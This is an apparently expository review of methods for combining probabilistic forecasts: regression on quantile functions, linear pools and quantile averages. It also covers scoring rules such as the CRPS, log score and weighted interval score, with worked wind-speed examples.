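# Combining Probabilistic Forecasts by Regression on Forecast Distributions: Methods and Evaluation

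## Forecast distributions and what it means to combine them

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the possible values of a quantity not yet observed. A point forecast of tomorrow's wind speed might be 8 metres per second, while a probabilistic forecast gives the probability that the speed will be below 6, above 10, or in any other range. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, list weather prediction, the Bank of England's inflation report and financial risk management among the areas where such forecasts were already in use.

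Forecast combination takes several distributions for the same quantity, each from a different model, and computes a single distribution from them. The original distributions are called component forecasts, and the result is the combined forecast. The simplest method averages the components with equal weights. A more complex method uses them as predictors in a regression, with coefficients estimated from past cases. *Forecast combinations*, a review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), credits the regression approach for point forecasts to Granger and Ramanathan, who in 1984 proposed regressing past outcomes on past forecasts by ordinary least squares. Regression is harder with whole distributions because the result must also be a distribution, and in many problems nobody ever observes the distribution that the regression should predict.

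### Ways of writing a forecast distribution

Two invented forecasts of wind speed, in metres per second, illustrate the different forms. Component A is a Normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 8 and standard deviation 1. Component B is Normal with mean 12 and standard deviation 2.

The density, f(x), shows how concentrated the probability is around each value. A's density peaks at 8, with a height of about 0.40. Probabilities are areas under the curve, not heights, and the total area is 1.

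The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x), is the probability that the outcome is at or below x, which equals the area under the density to the left of x. At 9, A's CDF is 0.84 and B's is 0.07, so a wind of 9 or less is likely under A and unlikely under B.

The quantile function turns the question round. It takes a probability level p and returns the value that the outcome stays below with that probability. Pegoraro and Beraha (2021), in *Projected Statistical Methods for Distributional Data on the Real Line*, define it as the smallest x at which F(x) has reached p, a wording that also covers CDFs with jumps or flat stretches. For a Normal distribution it has a simple form, Q(p) = mean + standard deviation × z(p), where z(p) is the standard Normal quantile: −1.28 at the 10% level, 0 at 50% and 1.28 at 90%. The two components then have these quantiles:

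| Component | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Normal, mean 8, standard deviation 1 | 6.72 | 8.00 | 9.28 |
| B: Normal, mean 12, standard deviation 2 | 9.44 | 12.00 | 14.56 |

A's 90% quantile lies below B's 10% quantile, so the two models disagree badly.

In practice, forecasters often report only selected points of the quantile function. Wang and colleagues mention the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles as a common choice, and all 99 percentiles as another. A short list is easy to collect and compare, but it loses information. To recover the full function, one must interpolate between the points and assume a shape for the tails beyond them.

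The last form is a sample, a set of random draws from the distribution. A sample from A might begin 7.4, 8.9, 8.1. Samples can record dependence between days, which the other forms usually leave out. Quantiles for Monday and Tuesday describe each day separately, while draws that each cover both days also show whether a windy Monday tends to come with a windy Tuesday. The hubverse is a set of open-source forecasting tools whose data format accepts quantiles, CDF values, category probabilities and samples. Its documentation, *Model output*, makes the same point about dependence. According to *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, the hubverse supported over a dozen collaborative modelling projects for public health agencies in 2024–2025.

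For a single quantity, the density, the CDF and the quantile function hold the same information, but averaging them across forecasts can give different results. Wu and Griffin (2026) explain in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* that a weighted average of densities or CDFs gives the linear pool, while a weighted average of quantile functions gives the quantile average, a different and sharper distribution.

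Some forms are also easier to use in a regression than others. A density must be non-negative and integrate to 1, and a CDF must rise from 0 to 1. A quantile function only has to be non-decreasing in p, which is the main reason for using quantile functions as predictors and responses. We can estimate the coefficients without imposing this constraint, then correct any output that violates it.

### Why forecasters combine

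Histories of forecast combination usually begin with Francis Galton, who visited a weight-judging competition in 1906 and found that the average of 787 guesses was remarkably close to the ox's actual weight. The modern literature dates from a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on weighting pairs of forecasts. By 2021, 13.8% of published forecasting papers were about combination, according to Wang and colleagues.

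Different models usually use partly different information. One wind model may use temperature and another the season, and a combination can draw on both. Their errors may also cancel. If the outcome in the example is 10, A's centre is 2 too low and B's is 2 too high, so the plain average of the two centres is exactly right. Even where neither effect is large, spreading the weight across models limits the damage from a bad choice, because nobody knows which model is right and the ranking can change when the process behind the data changes.

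Combining forecasts does not always help. If the outcome had been 7, both components would have been too high, and so would every average of them. Wang and colleagues warn that forecasts seldom fall neatly on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping data. Poor components can also make a simple average less accurate. Combining distributions is more complicated still because a model can be right about the centre but wrong about the spread, and the disagreement that helps to cancel errors in the centre also widens a linear pool.

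### What the forecaster eventually observes

Two problems can have identical inputs and still call for different regressions, depending on what arrives once the forecast period is over.

In some problems, the observed outcome is itself a whole distribution. Pegoraro and Beraha worked with wind speeds near a wind farm, recorded every ten minutes over 821 days. A complete day yields 144 readings, which form an empirical distribution with its own quantile function. Each past day's quantile function can serve directly as the response in a regression. The predictors were the quantile functions of four component forecasts, all built with Prophet, a forecasting model from Facebook. The forecasts differed in whether they used temperature and yearly seasonality.

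Each of those components gave a distribution for the day's *average* wind speed, which expresses uncertainty about one number, not the spread of speeds within the day. Averaging the four would only have produced another forecast of the daily average. A regression can learn to convert one kind of distribution into the other because it is fitted to several hundred days on which both were available.

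The output of such a regression is a best guess at tomorrow's quantile function, and it does not include the forecaster's uncertainty about that guess. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be calm, with readings that follow a Normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, or stormy, with mean 15 and the same standard deviation. The expected quantile function is that of a Normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, which matches neither kind of day. It may still be the right summary for someone planning around the typical range within a day, but someone betting on a single randomly chosen reading would need a distribution with two peaks.

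In most forecasting problems, each forecast distribution can be compared with only one observed value. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) deals with the British day-ahead market, where each delivery period has exactly one price to compare with the forecast distribution. Gneiting and colleagues describe the general situation as a kind of game in which nature picks a true distribution and the forecaster picks a predictive one. Everybody then sees a single draw from the true distribution, which itself remains hypothetical.

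A single outcome provides very little evidence about a quantile. B's 10% quantile is 9.44, and an outcome of 11 neither confirms nor refutes it. A thousand forecasts provide useful evidence, because about a hundred of the outcomes should fall below their respective 10% quantiles. A regression whose target is a single outcome for each forecast has to rely on this pattern across cases. Quantile regression does so by estimating a chosen quantile of the outcome instead of its mean, and regressions at different quantile levels together describe the whole distribution. When the inputs are component forecasts, the method is called quantile regression averaging.

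Treating the one observed number as a very narrow distribution, with a quantile function that is flat at that number, does not reduce the second problem to the first. Least squares then has the same response at every probability level, so it estimates the mean of the outcome at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels alike, and the fitted distribution shrinks towards a single point.

The same instrument can provide a single-outcome target, such as the wind at noon tomorrow, or a distribution-valued one, such as all of tomorrow's readings together. The tails of that observed distribution are still only estimates, because the lowest 1% of 144 readings is one or two readings.

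### Calibration, sharpness and data splits

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so judging it requires outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, and it depends only on the forecast. The middle 80% of A spans about 2.6 units and that of B about 5.1, so A is sharper, but this is no advantage if the outcomes lie around 12. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and their simulated example shows why calibration alone is not enough. In it, μ follows a Normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome given μ follows a Normal with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knows μ and issues the outcome's distribution given μ. Another ignores μ and always issues a Normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both pass the standard calibration check, but the second forecaster's distributions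 are 1.4 times as wide. Scores for whole distributions reward both calibration and sharpness.

Anyone who fits a combination also has to divide the past cases into training, validation and test data. They fit the coefficients on the training data, use the validation data to choose settings such as how strongly to penalise large coefficients, and use the test data only to measure the error of the finished method. Pegoraro and Beraha had component forecasts for 456 days and held out the last 100 as a test set. They used cross-validation on the other 356 to choose the penalty and decide whether to include an intercept. In cross-validation, different parts of the training data are used in turn as validation data.

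### Three families of combination

*The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (Zischke, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a combination as a set of component distributions and a function that merges them. In the standard procedure, the forecaster first estimates the component models, then holds them fixed and either sets or estimates the parameters of the merging function. The families below differ in how flexible that function is.

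An average with fixed weights requires no estimation. The weights are usually equal, and *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) calls this simple average a standard benchmark. Stacking uses the same formula but chooses the weights by past performance. One version, described in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025), scores the weights on forecasts that each component makes for a case left out of its fitting. In both families the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the result is always a valid distribution.

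The guarantee comes with a restriction, because an average of A and B has a mean between 8 and 12 whatever the weights. If outcomes centre on 7, stacking can get the mean no closer than 8, by putting all the weight on A. A regression with an intercept can subtract the difference. It can also stretch or shrink the distribution, and it can give a component a negative weight, which helps when that component mainly reveals an error it shares with another. In its most general form, it can use the lower tail of an input, for example, to help predict the median of the output. This flexibility requires estimating more coefficients from the same data, and estimated weights often fail to beat equal ones even when there are only a few to estimate.

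The table describes the plain versions, but published methods can combine features of both. Some pools pass the averaged CDF through a fitted curve to correct its spread, a separate step that Wu and Griffin call recalibration. Wang and colleagues describe an aggregation method whose weights depend on pairs of quantile levels. Conversely, a regression with no intercept and non-negative coefficients that sum to one lacks most of the features that distinguish regression from a pool.

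| What the method may do to its inputs | Average with fixed weights | Stacking with fitted weights | Regression with free coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the components that did well in the past | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove a bias that all components share | No | No | Yes, with an intercept |
| Change the spread at will | No, the inputs and the formula determine it | No, only the weights can move it | Yes |
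| Use negative weights | No | No | Yes |
| Let one part of an input distribution inform another part of the output | No | No | Yes, with coefficients that link different levels |
| Guarantee a valid distribution without a repair step | Yes | Yes | No |

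## Measuring the error of a forecast distribution

Forecasters choose an error measure before fitting a combination, because they normally fit the weights or coefficients by minimising that measure on past cases. They then normally use the same measure on the test set to check whether the combination beat its components. The choice of measure can change both the fitted weights and which forecast scores best. All the measures below are losses, so lower is better, although some papers reverse the sign and treat the score as a reward.

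This example reuses the two invented wind forecasts. Forecast A is Normal with mean 8 and standard deviation 1, forecast B is Normal with mean 12 and standard deviation 2, and the observed wind speed is 11 metres per second.

### Pinball loss

Pinball loss measures the error of one forecast quantile. Let q be the forecast quantile at level p, and y the outcome:

- if y is at or above q, the loss is p × (y − q);
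- if y is below q, the loss is (1 − p) × (q − y).

At the 90% level, an outcome one unit above the forecast quantile q gives a loss of 0.9, and an outcome one unit below it gives a loss of 0.1. Raising q by a small amount d reduces the loss by p × d when the outcome lies above q and increases it by (1 − p) × d when the outcome lies below. These effects balance on average when the outcome falls below q with probability p, so the average loss is smallest when q is the true quantile at level p. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) uses the term "consistent" for a score that the true quantile minimises on average.

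With an outcome of 11, A's losses at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels are 0.43, 1.50 and 1.55. B's are 0.16, 0.50 and 0.36.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below the outcome y and 1 from y upwards, which is the CDF of a forecast that put all its probability on y. The CRPS integrates the squared difference between the forecast CDF and this step function. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) equivalently describes the CRPS as the integral of the Brier score over all thresholds x. The Brier score at x is the squared error of F(x), the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below x.

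The CRPS is also twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels p from 0 to 1. The proof takes three steps.

1. Take the levels whose forecast quantile Q(p) lies below y. Twice their pinball loss is 2p × (y − Q(p)), and y − Q(p) is the length of the stretch from Q(p) to y.
2. Instead of adding up these stretches level by level, go through the points x below y one at a time. A point x lies in the stretch for every level p up to F(x), so it contributes the integral of 2p from 0 to F(x), which is F(x)².
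3. By the same argument, a point x above y contributes the integral of 2(1 − p) from F(x) to 1, which is (1 − F(x))². These are the two halves of the CRPS formula.

So a regression that minimises pinball loss at many levels also minimises an approximation to the CRPS.

For a Normal forecast the integral has a closed form, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give with the opposite sign. Write z for (y − mean) / standard deviation, Φ for the standard Normal CDF and φ for its density. Then

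CRPS = standard deviation × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

For A, z is 3 and the bracket is 2.992 + 0.009 − 0.564, so the CRPS is 2.44. For B, z is −0.5 and the bracket is 0.191 + 0.704 − 0.564 = 0.331. Multiplying by 2 gives a CRPS of 0.66.

The result is in metres per second, the unit of the outcome. For a point forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error. A point forecast of 8 would have scored 3 and one of 12 would have scored 1, so including some uncertainty improved both components' scores.

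A third formula suits forecasts given as samples. The CRPS equals the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. For B, this is again 1.79 − 1.13 = 0.66. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that if the draws are sorted first, the computing time grows almost linearly with the number of draws.

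### When the forecast is a short list of quantiles

Many archives hold only a few quantiles per forecast. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score for this case. It starts from the interval score of a central prediction interval with nominal coverage 1 − α. This is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, 2/α times the distance by which it missed. With K intervals and a median m,

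WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score of interval k)] / (K + ½)

With these weights, the formula equals twice the average pinball loss over all reported quantiles. With only the three quantiles above, A scores 2.32 and B scores 0.68, close to their CRPS values.

The Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected pandemic forecasts from many teams in the United States, asked for a median and 11 intervals, or 23 quantiles in all. The quantile levels are closer together in the tails, so a score computed from these quantiles gives the tails slightly more weight than the CRPS does. Bracher and colleagues compared the two scores on 26 models from FluSight, an influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that they agreed almost perfectly. The same 11 intervals are still used to evaluate epidemic forecasts, for instance in *A systematic comparison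 of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026).

### The log score

The log score is −log f(y), the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. A's density at 11 is 0.0044, so its log score is 5.42. B's density there is 0.176, so its log score is 1.74. Minimising the average log score is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting statistical models.

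| Loss at outcome 11 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball, 10% level | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Pinball, 50% level | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Pinball, 90% level | 1.55 | 0.36 |
| CRPS | 2.44 | 0.66 |
| Log score | 5.42 | 1.74 |

The log score needs a density, which a list of quantiles does not provide. Interpolation can fill the gaps between quantiles, but beyond the outermost ones the analyst has to assume a tail, and the score of any outcome that falls there depends heavily on that assumption. Such outcomes are not rare. Bracher and colleagues note that with more than 50 US states and territories, about one outcome a week would fall outside the 98% interval of even a perfectly calibrated model.

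### Proper scores

Suppose the outcome follows a distribution G. A score is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than G, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Under a proper score, a forecaster who believes the outcome follows G minimizes their expected score by reporting G.

Dombry and Zaoui (2024), in *Distributional regression*, prove in one line that the CRPS is strictly proper. The expected CRPS of a forecast F exceeds that of the true distribution G by ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, which is never negative and is zero only if F and G agree. The log score is also strictly proper. Pinball loss is proper but not strictly so, because it depends on only one quantile of the forecast.

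Some reasonable-looking measures favor forecasts that are too narrow. One such measure rewards a forecast with its density at the outcome, without taking the logarithm. If outcomes follow A's distribution, the average reward for A is 0.28. A forecast with the same mean and half the standard deviation is overconfident, but its average reward is 0.36, and the reward keeps rising as the forecast narrows. Taking the logarithm removes the incentive to narrow the forecast, since the expected log score, for which lower is better, is 1.42 for A and 2.23 for the narrow forecast. Gneiting and Raftery use a similar example to show that the plain density is improper.

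The FluSight forecasting challenge made the same kind of mistake. Until its 2018/2019 edition, it used a version of the log score that also counted probability in categories near the observed one. This was meant to credit forecasts that were close enough for practical purposes, but it made the score improper. Bracher and colleagues add that FluSight's rule of cutting off very bad log scores at a fixed value also makes the score improper.

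### Squared Wasserstein distance

For a distribution-valued target, such as a day's wind readings, the squared Wasserstein distance compares the forecast and observed quantile functions level by level:

W² = ∫ (Q_forecast(p) − Q_observed(p))² dp, with p running from 0 to 1

Chen, King and Yu (2026), in *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation*, split the squared 2-Wasserstein distance into the squared difference between the means, the squared difference between the standard deviations, and a shape term, which is zero when one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other. Suppose a day's readings follow a Normal distribution with mean 11 and standard deviation 1.5. The squared distance is then 9 + 0.25 = 9.25 for forecast A and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for forecast B. This measure is convenient for regression because fitting a linear combination of quantile functions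 to an observed quantile function becomes a least-squares problem.

It should not score a whole distribution against one observed number. The observed quantile function is then flat at y, and the integral becomes

W² = variance of the forecast + (mean of the forecast − y)²

With y = 11, A scores 1 + 9 = 10 and B scores 4 + 1 = 5. A forecast that puts all its probability on 12 scores 1. Whatever the outcome, this point forecast scores 4 lower than B, because B's variance is 4. Even if B is exactly right, its expected score is 8, while the point forecast's is 4. The CRPS ranks them correctly, with expected values of 1.13 for B and 1.60 for the point forecast. Gneiting and Raftery identify the Wasserstein-type score as improper, along with a published model-choice criterion that also adds squared error and variance.

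A milder form of the problem remains when there are several readings per case. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) shows that Wasserstein distances are proper only in the limit of infinitely many observations. Its example uses the unsquared distance and outcomes distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. With one observation, the true distribution has an expected distance of 1/3, but a point forecast at 1/2 has a lower one, 1/4. In simulations with up to 25 observations, a false forecast made of a few evenly spaced points still had a lower average distance than the true distribution.

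The distortion shrinks quickly as the number of readings grows. For independent Normal readings, the forecast with the lowest expected squared distance has a standard deviation about 11% too small with 10 readings and about 1% too small with 144. This is a distortion only if the aim is to predict the quantiles of the underlying distribution rather than those of the recorded readings.

When each case has few readings, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend measures derived from proper scores, such as the integrated squared difference between the two CDFs. This difference is easy to compute because it ranks forecasts in the same order as the average CRPS over the individual readings.

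### How the scores disagree

Every proper score ranks the true distribution first, but two proper scores can rank a pair of wrong forecasts differently, however much data there is. Proper scores differ most clearly in how heavily they penalize a miss in the tail. If the outcome had been 14, twice as far from A's mean, A's CRPS would have risen from 2.44 to 5.44, roughly in proportion to the distance. A's log score would have risen from 5.42 to 18.92, because the log score of a Normal forecast grows with the square of the distance.

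Bracher and colleagues construct an example in which the log score and the weighted interval score favor different forecasts. Two forecasts of a count have means of 60 and 80 and standard deviations of about 31 and 27, and the observed count is 190. Lower is better for both scores. The first forecast has the better log score (9.37 against 9.69) because its tail is slightly heavier. The second has the better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles are closer to 190. If the count is a number of hospital beds, the second forecast is arguably more useful, because its 95% quantile of 128 beds, though still far too low, is a better basis for preparation than the first forecast's 118.

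The scores also differ in which errors of spread they tolerate. Suppose outcomes follow A's distribution and two forecasts have the right mean, one with double the true variance and one with half. Their expected scores are:

| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| True variance | 0.564 | 1.42 |
| Double the variance | 0.584 | 1.52 |
| Half the variance | 0.578 | 1.57 |

The CRPS is lower for the overconfident forecast and the log score is lower for the vague one. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that the CRPS result holds for any shape of distribution, provided the forecasts are stretched or shrunken copies of the true distribution. For the log score, the direction depends on the shape. They also ranked leading models from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub by both scores.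 One model ranked sixth by log score and second by CRPS, another ranked fourth by log score and eighth by CRPS, and the hub's own ensemble ranked first by both. Because the CRPS penalizes overconfidence less than vagueness, fitting a combination by CRPS may make it slightly too narrow if it cannot match the true distribution.

The CRPS and the log score also differ when averaged over cases. The expected CRPS of a perfect Normal forecast is 0.56 times its standard deviation, so volatile cases carry more weight in the average. This may be desirable, since large errors in busy periods often do more harm, but a few windy weeks can then determine which forecast scores better. By contrast, changing the unit of measurement adds the same constant to every log score, so differences between forecasts stay the same.

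### Giving extra weight to the tails

A forecaster who cares mainly about storms may want a score that concentrates on them, but Wu and Griffin warn that simple weighting makes the log score improper. Suppose the log score is counted only when the wind exceeds 15 metres per second and is set to zero otherwise. Doubling the forecast density above 15 then improves the score by 0.69 on every stormy day and has no effect on other days, whether or not the higher density is justified. Wu and Griffin point to the censored likelihood score as one remedy. For an outcome outside the region of interest, it replaces the zero with the negative logarithm of the total probability that the forecast gave to staying outside. If storms really have a probability of 5%, doubling the forecast probability from 5% to 10% now improves the average score by 0.035 through stormy days and worsens it by 0.051 through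 the others.

The CRPS is easier to adapt. One can multiply the squared CDF gap at each threshold x by a non-negative weight before integrating, or weight the pinball losses by quantile level. Both versions stay proper as long as the weights do not depend on the outcome. Averaging the ordinary scores over only the days that turned out stormy violates this condition.

Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, even with a proper weighted score, for any distribution there is another with a different kind of extreme tail and an expected score arbitrarily close to the first's. Good average scores are therefore weak evidence that a forecast is accurate for events more extreme than those in the data.

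### Matching the measure to the task

| Measure | What the forecast must supply | Suitable target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss | One quantile | Single outcome, one level of interest | Ignores the rest of the distribution |
| Weighted interval score | A few quantiles | Single outcome | Little information beyond the outermost quantiles |
| CRPS | CDF, quantile function or sample | Single outcome | Mild on tail misses |
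| Log score | Density | Single outcome, where a badly missed tail is costly | One miss can dominate the average |
| Squared Wasserstein distance | Quantile function | Observed distribution with many readings | Improper with one reading, biased towards narrow forecasts with few |

Using the same measure for fitting and judging is a sensible default, though it does not always help. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) simulated heavy-tailed financial returns, fitted a simpler model that assumed Normal shocks, using one score at a time, and compared the fitted versions on later data. When the model could shift its mean, fitting by a given score produced the best results on that score. When the mean was fixed at zero, the model could no longer move towards extreme returns, and fitting by the matching score was no longer reliably better. On actual stock-index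 returns, the gains from matching were slightly larger for single models than for a linear pool. A pool is more flexible and so less badly wrong, which means the choice of score makes less difference.

Theory also supports using the CRPS at every stage. Dombry and Zaoui use it to fit models, select one of them and set the weights of a linear pool. They show that, with independent cases and well-behaved tails, the expected loss from choosing weights on a validation sample instead of using the best possible weights shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

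### The PIT histogram

A score combines all the faults of a forecast into one number. To identify the faults, forecasters use the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome, F(y). With an outcome of 11, the PIT value is 0.999 for forecast A and 0.31 for forecast B. One value means little, but over many cases the values from a calibrated forecast should spread evenly between 0 and 1, giving a flat histogram.

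Suppose outcomes follow B's distribution, with mean 12 and standard deviation 2, and the histogram has ten bars that should each hold 10% of the cases.

| Forecast issued | Lowest bar | Highest bar | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 12, standard deviation 1 (too narrow) | 26% | 26% | U |
| Mean 12, standard deviation 4 (too wide) | 0.5% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Mean 13, standard deviation 2 (too high) | 22% | 4% | Tilt towards 0 |

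A forecast that tends to be too low produces the opposite tilt, with values concentrated near 1. When only quantiles are available, one can still draw the histogram by counting the outcomes between each pair of neighbouring quantiles.

In the simulated example by Gneiting and colleagues, both forecasters have flat histograms, but the expected CRPS is 0.56 for the one who knows μ and 0.80 for the one who ignores it. A decomposition that Waghmare and Ziegel describe explains this difference by writing the expected score as miscalibration, minus discrimination (how much the forecasts distinguish one case from another), plus the uncertainty of the outcome. Both forecasters have zero miscalibration and an uncertainty of 0.80, but discrimination is 0.23 for the one who knows μ and zero for the other.

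The better of two forecasts can have the worse histogram. Bracher and colleagues compared two influenza models, KCDE and SARIMA, from the 2016/2017 FluSight season. Both histograms had a hump, and KCDE's was more pronounced. KCDE's 80% intervals contained every outcome, while SARIMA's contained 88%. But KCDE had the lower weighted interval score, 0.25 against 0.35 percentage points, because its intervals were about as wide as SARIMA's on average and its penalties for outcomes outside them were smaller.

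## Averages and weighted pools

A forecaster with several component distributions can average their CDFs or their quantile functions. Estimating the extra coefficients of a regression is worthwhile only if the regression forecasts better than both averages.

### The linear pool

The linear pool is a weighted average of the component CDFs:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₖFₖ(x)

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. At 9 metres per second, forecast A's CDF is 0.84 and forecast B's is 0.07, so the equally weighted pool's CDF is 0.45. To draw a random value from the pool, one picks a component with probability equal to its weight and then draws from that component.

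The pool's mean, μ̄, is the weighted average of the component means μᵢ. Its variance has two parts, which Wu and Griffin write as

variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first sum is the average component variance, and the second measures the spread of the component means. For A and B with equal weights, the average variance is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Both means lie 2 from the pooled mean of 10, so the second sum is 2² = 4. The pool's variance is therefore 6.5 and its standard deviation is 2.55, which makes it wider than either component. It also has two peaks, a tall one near 8 and a lower one near 12.

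### The quantile average

The quantile average applies the weights to the quantile functions instead:

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + … + wₖQₖ(p)

With equal weights, the quantile average has its 10% quantile at 8.08, halfway between 6.72 and 9.44, and its 90% quantile at 11.92, halfway between 9.28 and 14.56. The result is a Normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1.5. If the components differ only in location and scale, their quantile average has the same shape as they do.

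To draw from a quantile average, one picks a single random level p, reads off every component's quantile at that level, and averages them. The standard deviation of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the standard deviations, so the variance of the quantile average is at most the average component variance. The linear pool has the same mean, but its variance is at least the average component variance. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, credit the comparison of means and variances to a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, which argued for averaging quantiles.

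The quantile average also suits archives that hold only a few quantiles per forecast, because one can average them directly. A linear pool needs a full CDF from each component, which one would first have to reconstruct from the quantiles. Taylor and Meng note that the weights of a quantile average need only be non-negative and, unlike those of a linear pool, do not have to sum to one for the result to be a valid distribution.

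| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | CRPS if the outcome is 11 | CRPS if the outcome is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 2.44 | 0.60 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 0.66 | 3.88 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 10 | 2.55 | 0.96 | 1.65 |
| Quantile average, equal weights | 10 | 1.5 | 0.61 | 2.18 |

### What averaging guarantees

The average of A's and B's scores is 1.55 for an outcome of 11 and 2.24 for an outcome of 7. Both combinations score better than that in both columns. For any outcome, neither method of averaging forecasts can give a higher CRPS than the weighted average of the components' scores.

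For the linear pool, fix a threshold x and write aᵢ for the error Fᵢ(x) − 1{x ≥ y}. The pool's error at x is the weighted average of the aᵢ. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, and integrating over x gives the result. With two equally weighted components, the saving has an exact size, because

((a₁ + a₂)/2)² = (a₁² + a₂²)/2 − (a₁ − a₂)²/4

The last term contains only the difference between the two CDFs, because the outcome cancels out. For A and B it integrates to 0.59, so the linear pool's score is 0.59 better than the average of the components' scores, whatever wind is observed.

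At any level p, pinball loss is a convex function of the forecast quantile, because its graph is two straight lines that form a V at the outcome. The loss at the averaged quantile is therefore at most the average of the individual losses. Integrating pinball loss over p and doubling the result gives the CRPS, so the CRPS of the quantile average is at most the average CRPS of the individual forecasts. Taylor and Meng prove this inequality, which the 2013 paper had not covered for the CRPS.

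Averaging quantiles reduces the loss below the components' average only at levels where the component quantiles lie on opposite sides of the outcome, because the loss is linear on each side. With an outcome of 11, this happens at most levels and the reduction is 0.94. With an outcome of 7, nearly all the quantiles of both components are too high, and the reduction falls to 0.06.

The linear pool can still score worse than the best component, because the guarantee covers only the components' average score. With an outcome of 11, the pool scores 0.96, which is worse than B's 0.66. The equation above shows that an equally weighted linear pool beats both components when their scores differ by less than twice the saving. Here, twice the saving is 1.19, but the scores of A and B differ by 1.77. The same rule holds for scores averaged over many cases, so equal weights are most useful when the components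 are about equally good and disagree a lot.

### Why a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

In *Combining predictive distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) prove that a pool of calibrated components is too wide unless the components are identical. They credit Stephen Hora with proving in 2004 that a mixture of two different calibrated densities cannot be calibrated. Their theorem covers any number of components and shows the direction of the error.

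The pool's PIT value, its CDF at the outcome, is the weighted average of the components' PIT values. For a calibrated component, these values have a flat histogram, so their variance is 1/12, or 0.083. Averaging two such quantities with equal weights gives a variance of

(1/12) × (1 + ρ)/2

where ρ is their correlation. If ρ is 0.6, the variance is 0.067. It reaches 0.083 only with perfect correlation, which would make the two forecasts the same. In every other case the pool's PIT values crowd towards the middle, and the histogram has the hump of a forecast that is too wide.

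Gneiting and Ranjan illustrate this with a simulation. The outcome is the sum of one public signal, three private signals and noise. These five variables are independent Normals with variance 1, and the third private signal is multiplied by 1.1 in the sum. Each of three forecasters sees the public signal and one private signal, and issues the correct distribution given those two signals. The forecasters' distributions have standard deviations between 1.73 and 1.79. A linear pool with weights fitted on 500 cases had a typical standard deviation of 1.94 on 500 new cases, and its PIT variance was 0.066.

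The pool still had a better log score on the test cases than any component, 1.92 against 1.99 for the best of them. The pool was too wide, but combining the components' information improved the score more than the excess width worsened it.

Averaging quantiles reduces the excess spread in this design but doesn't remove it. With equal weights, the quantile average has a standard deviation of 1.77 and the linear pool about 1.96. Both have the same centre, but the errors around that centre have a standard deviation of only 1.56. The errors of the three component means partly cancel when averaged, so the combined centre is more accurate than any component's. Neither formula narrows the distribution to account for this, but a method with a free coefficient for the spread can.

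### When the wider pool is the safer choice

Component forecasts are often overconfident, and the extra width of a linear pool then helps. Gneiting and Ranjan give this as one reason linear pools do well in practice. A quantile average of overconfident forecasts tends to stay overconfident. Taylor and Meng report that Roger Cooke and others advise against averaging quantiles for that reason, based on many studies of expert judgement. Lichtendahl and co-authors found the opposite in surveys of macroeconomic forecasters.

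The better way to combine forecasts also depends on why the components disagree. Suppose A and B represent two equally likely weather patterns, and one of the two forecasts is exactly right. The equally weighted linear pool is then the true distribution. The quantile average's 80% interval, from 8.08 to 11.92, would contain the outcome only 46% of the time because it covers the gap between the two patterns. If A and B instead each contain part of the relevant information, and their errors tend to cancel, the outcome will usually lie between them and the quantile average does better.

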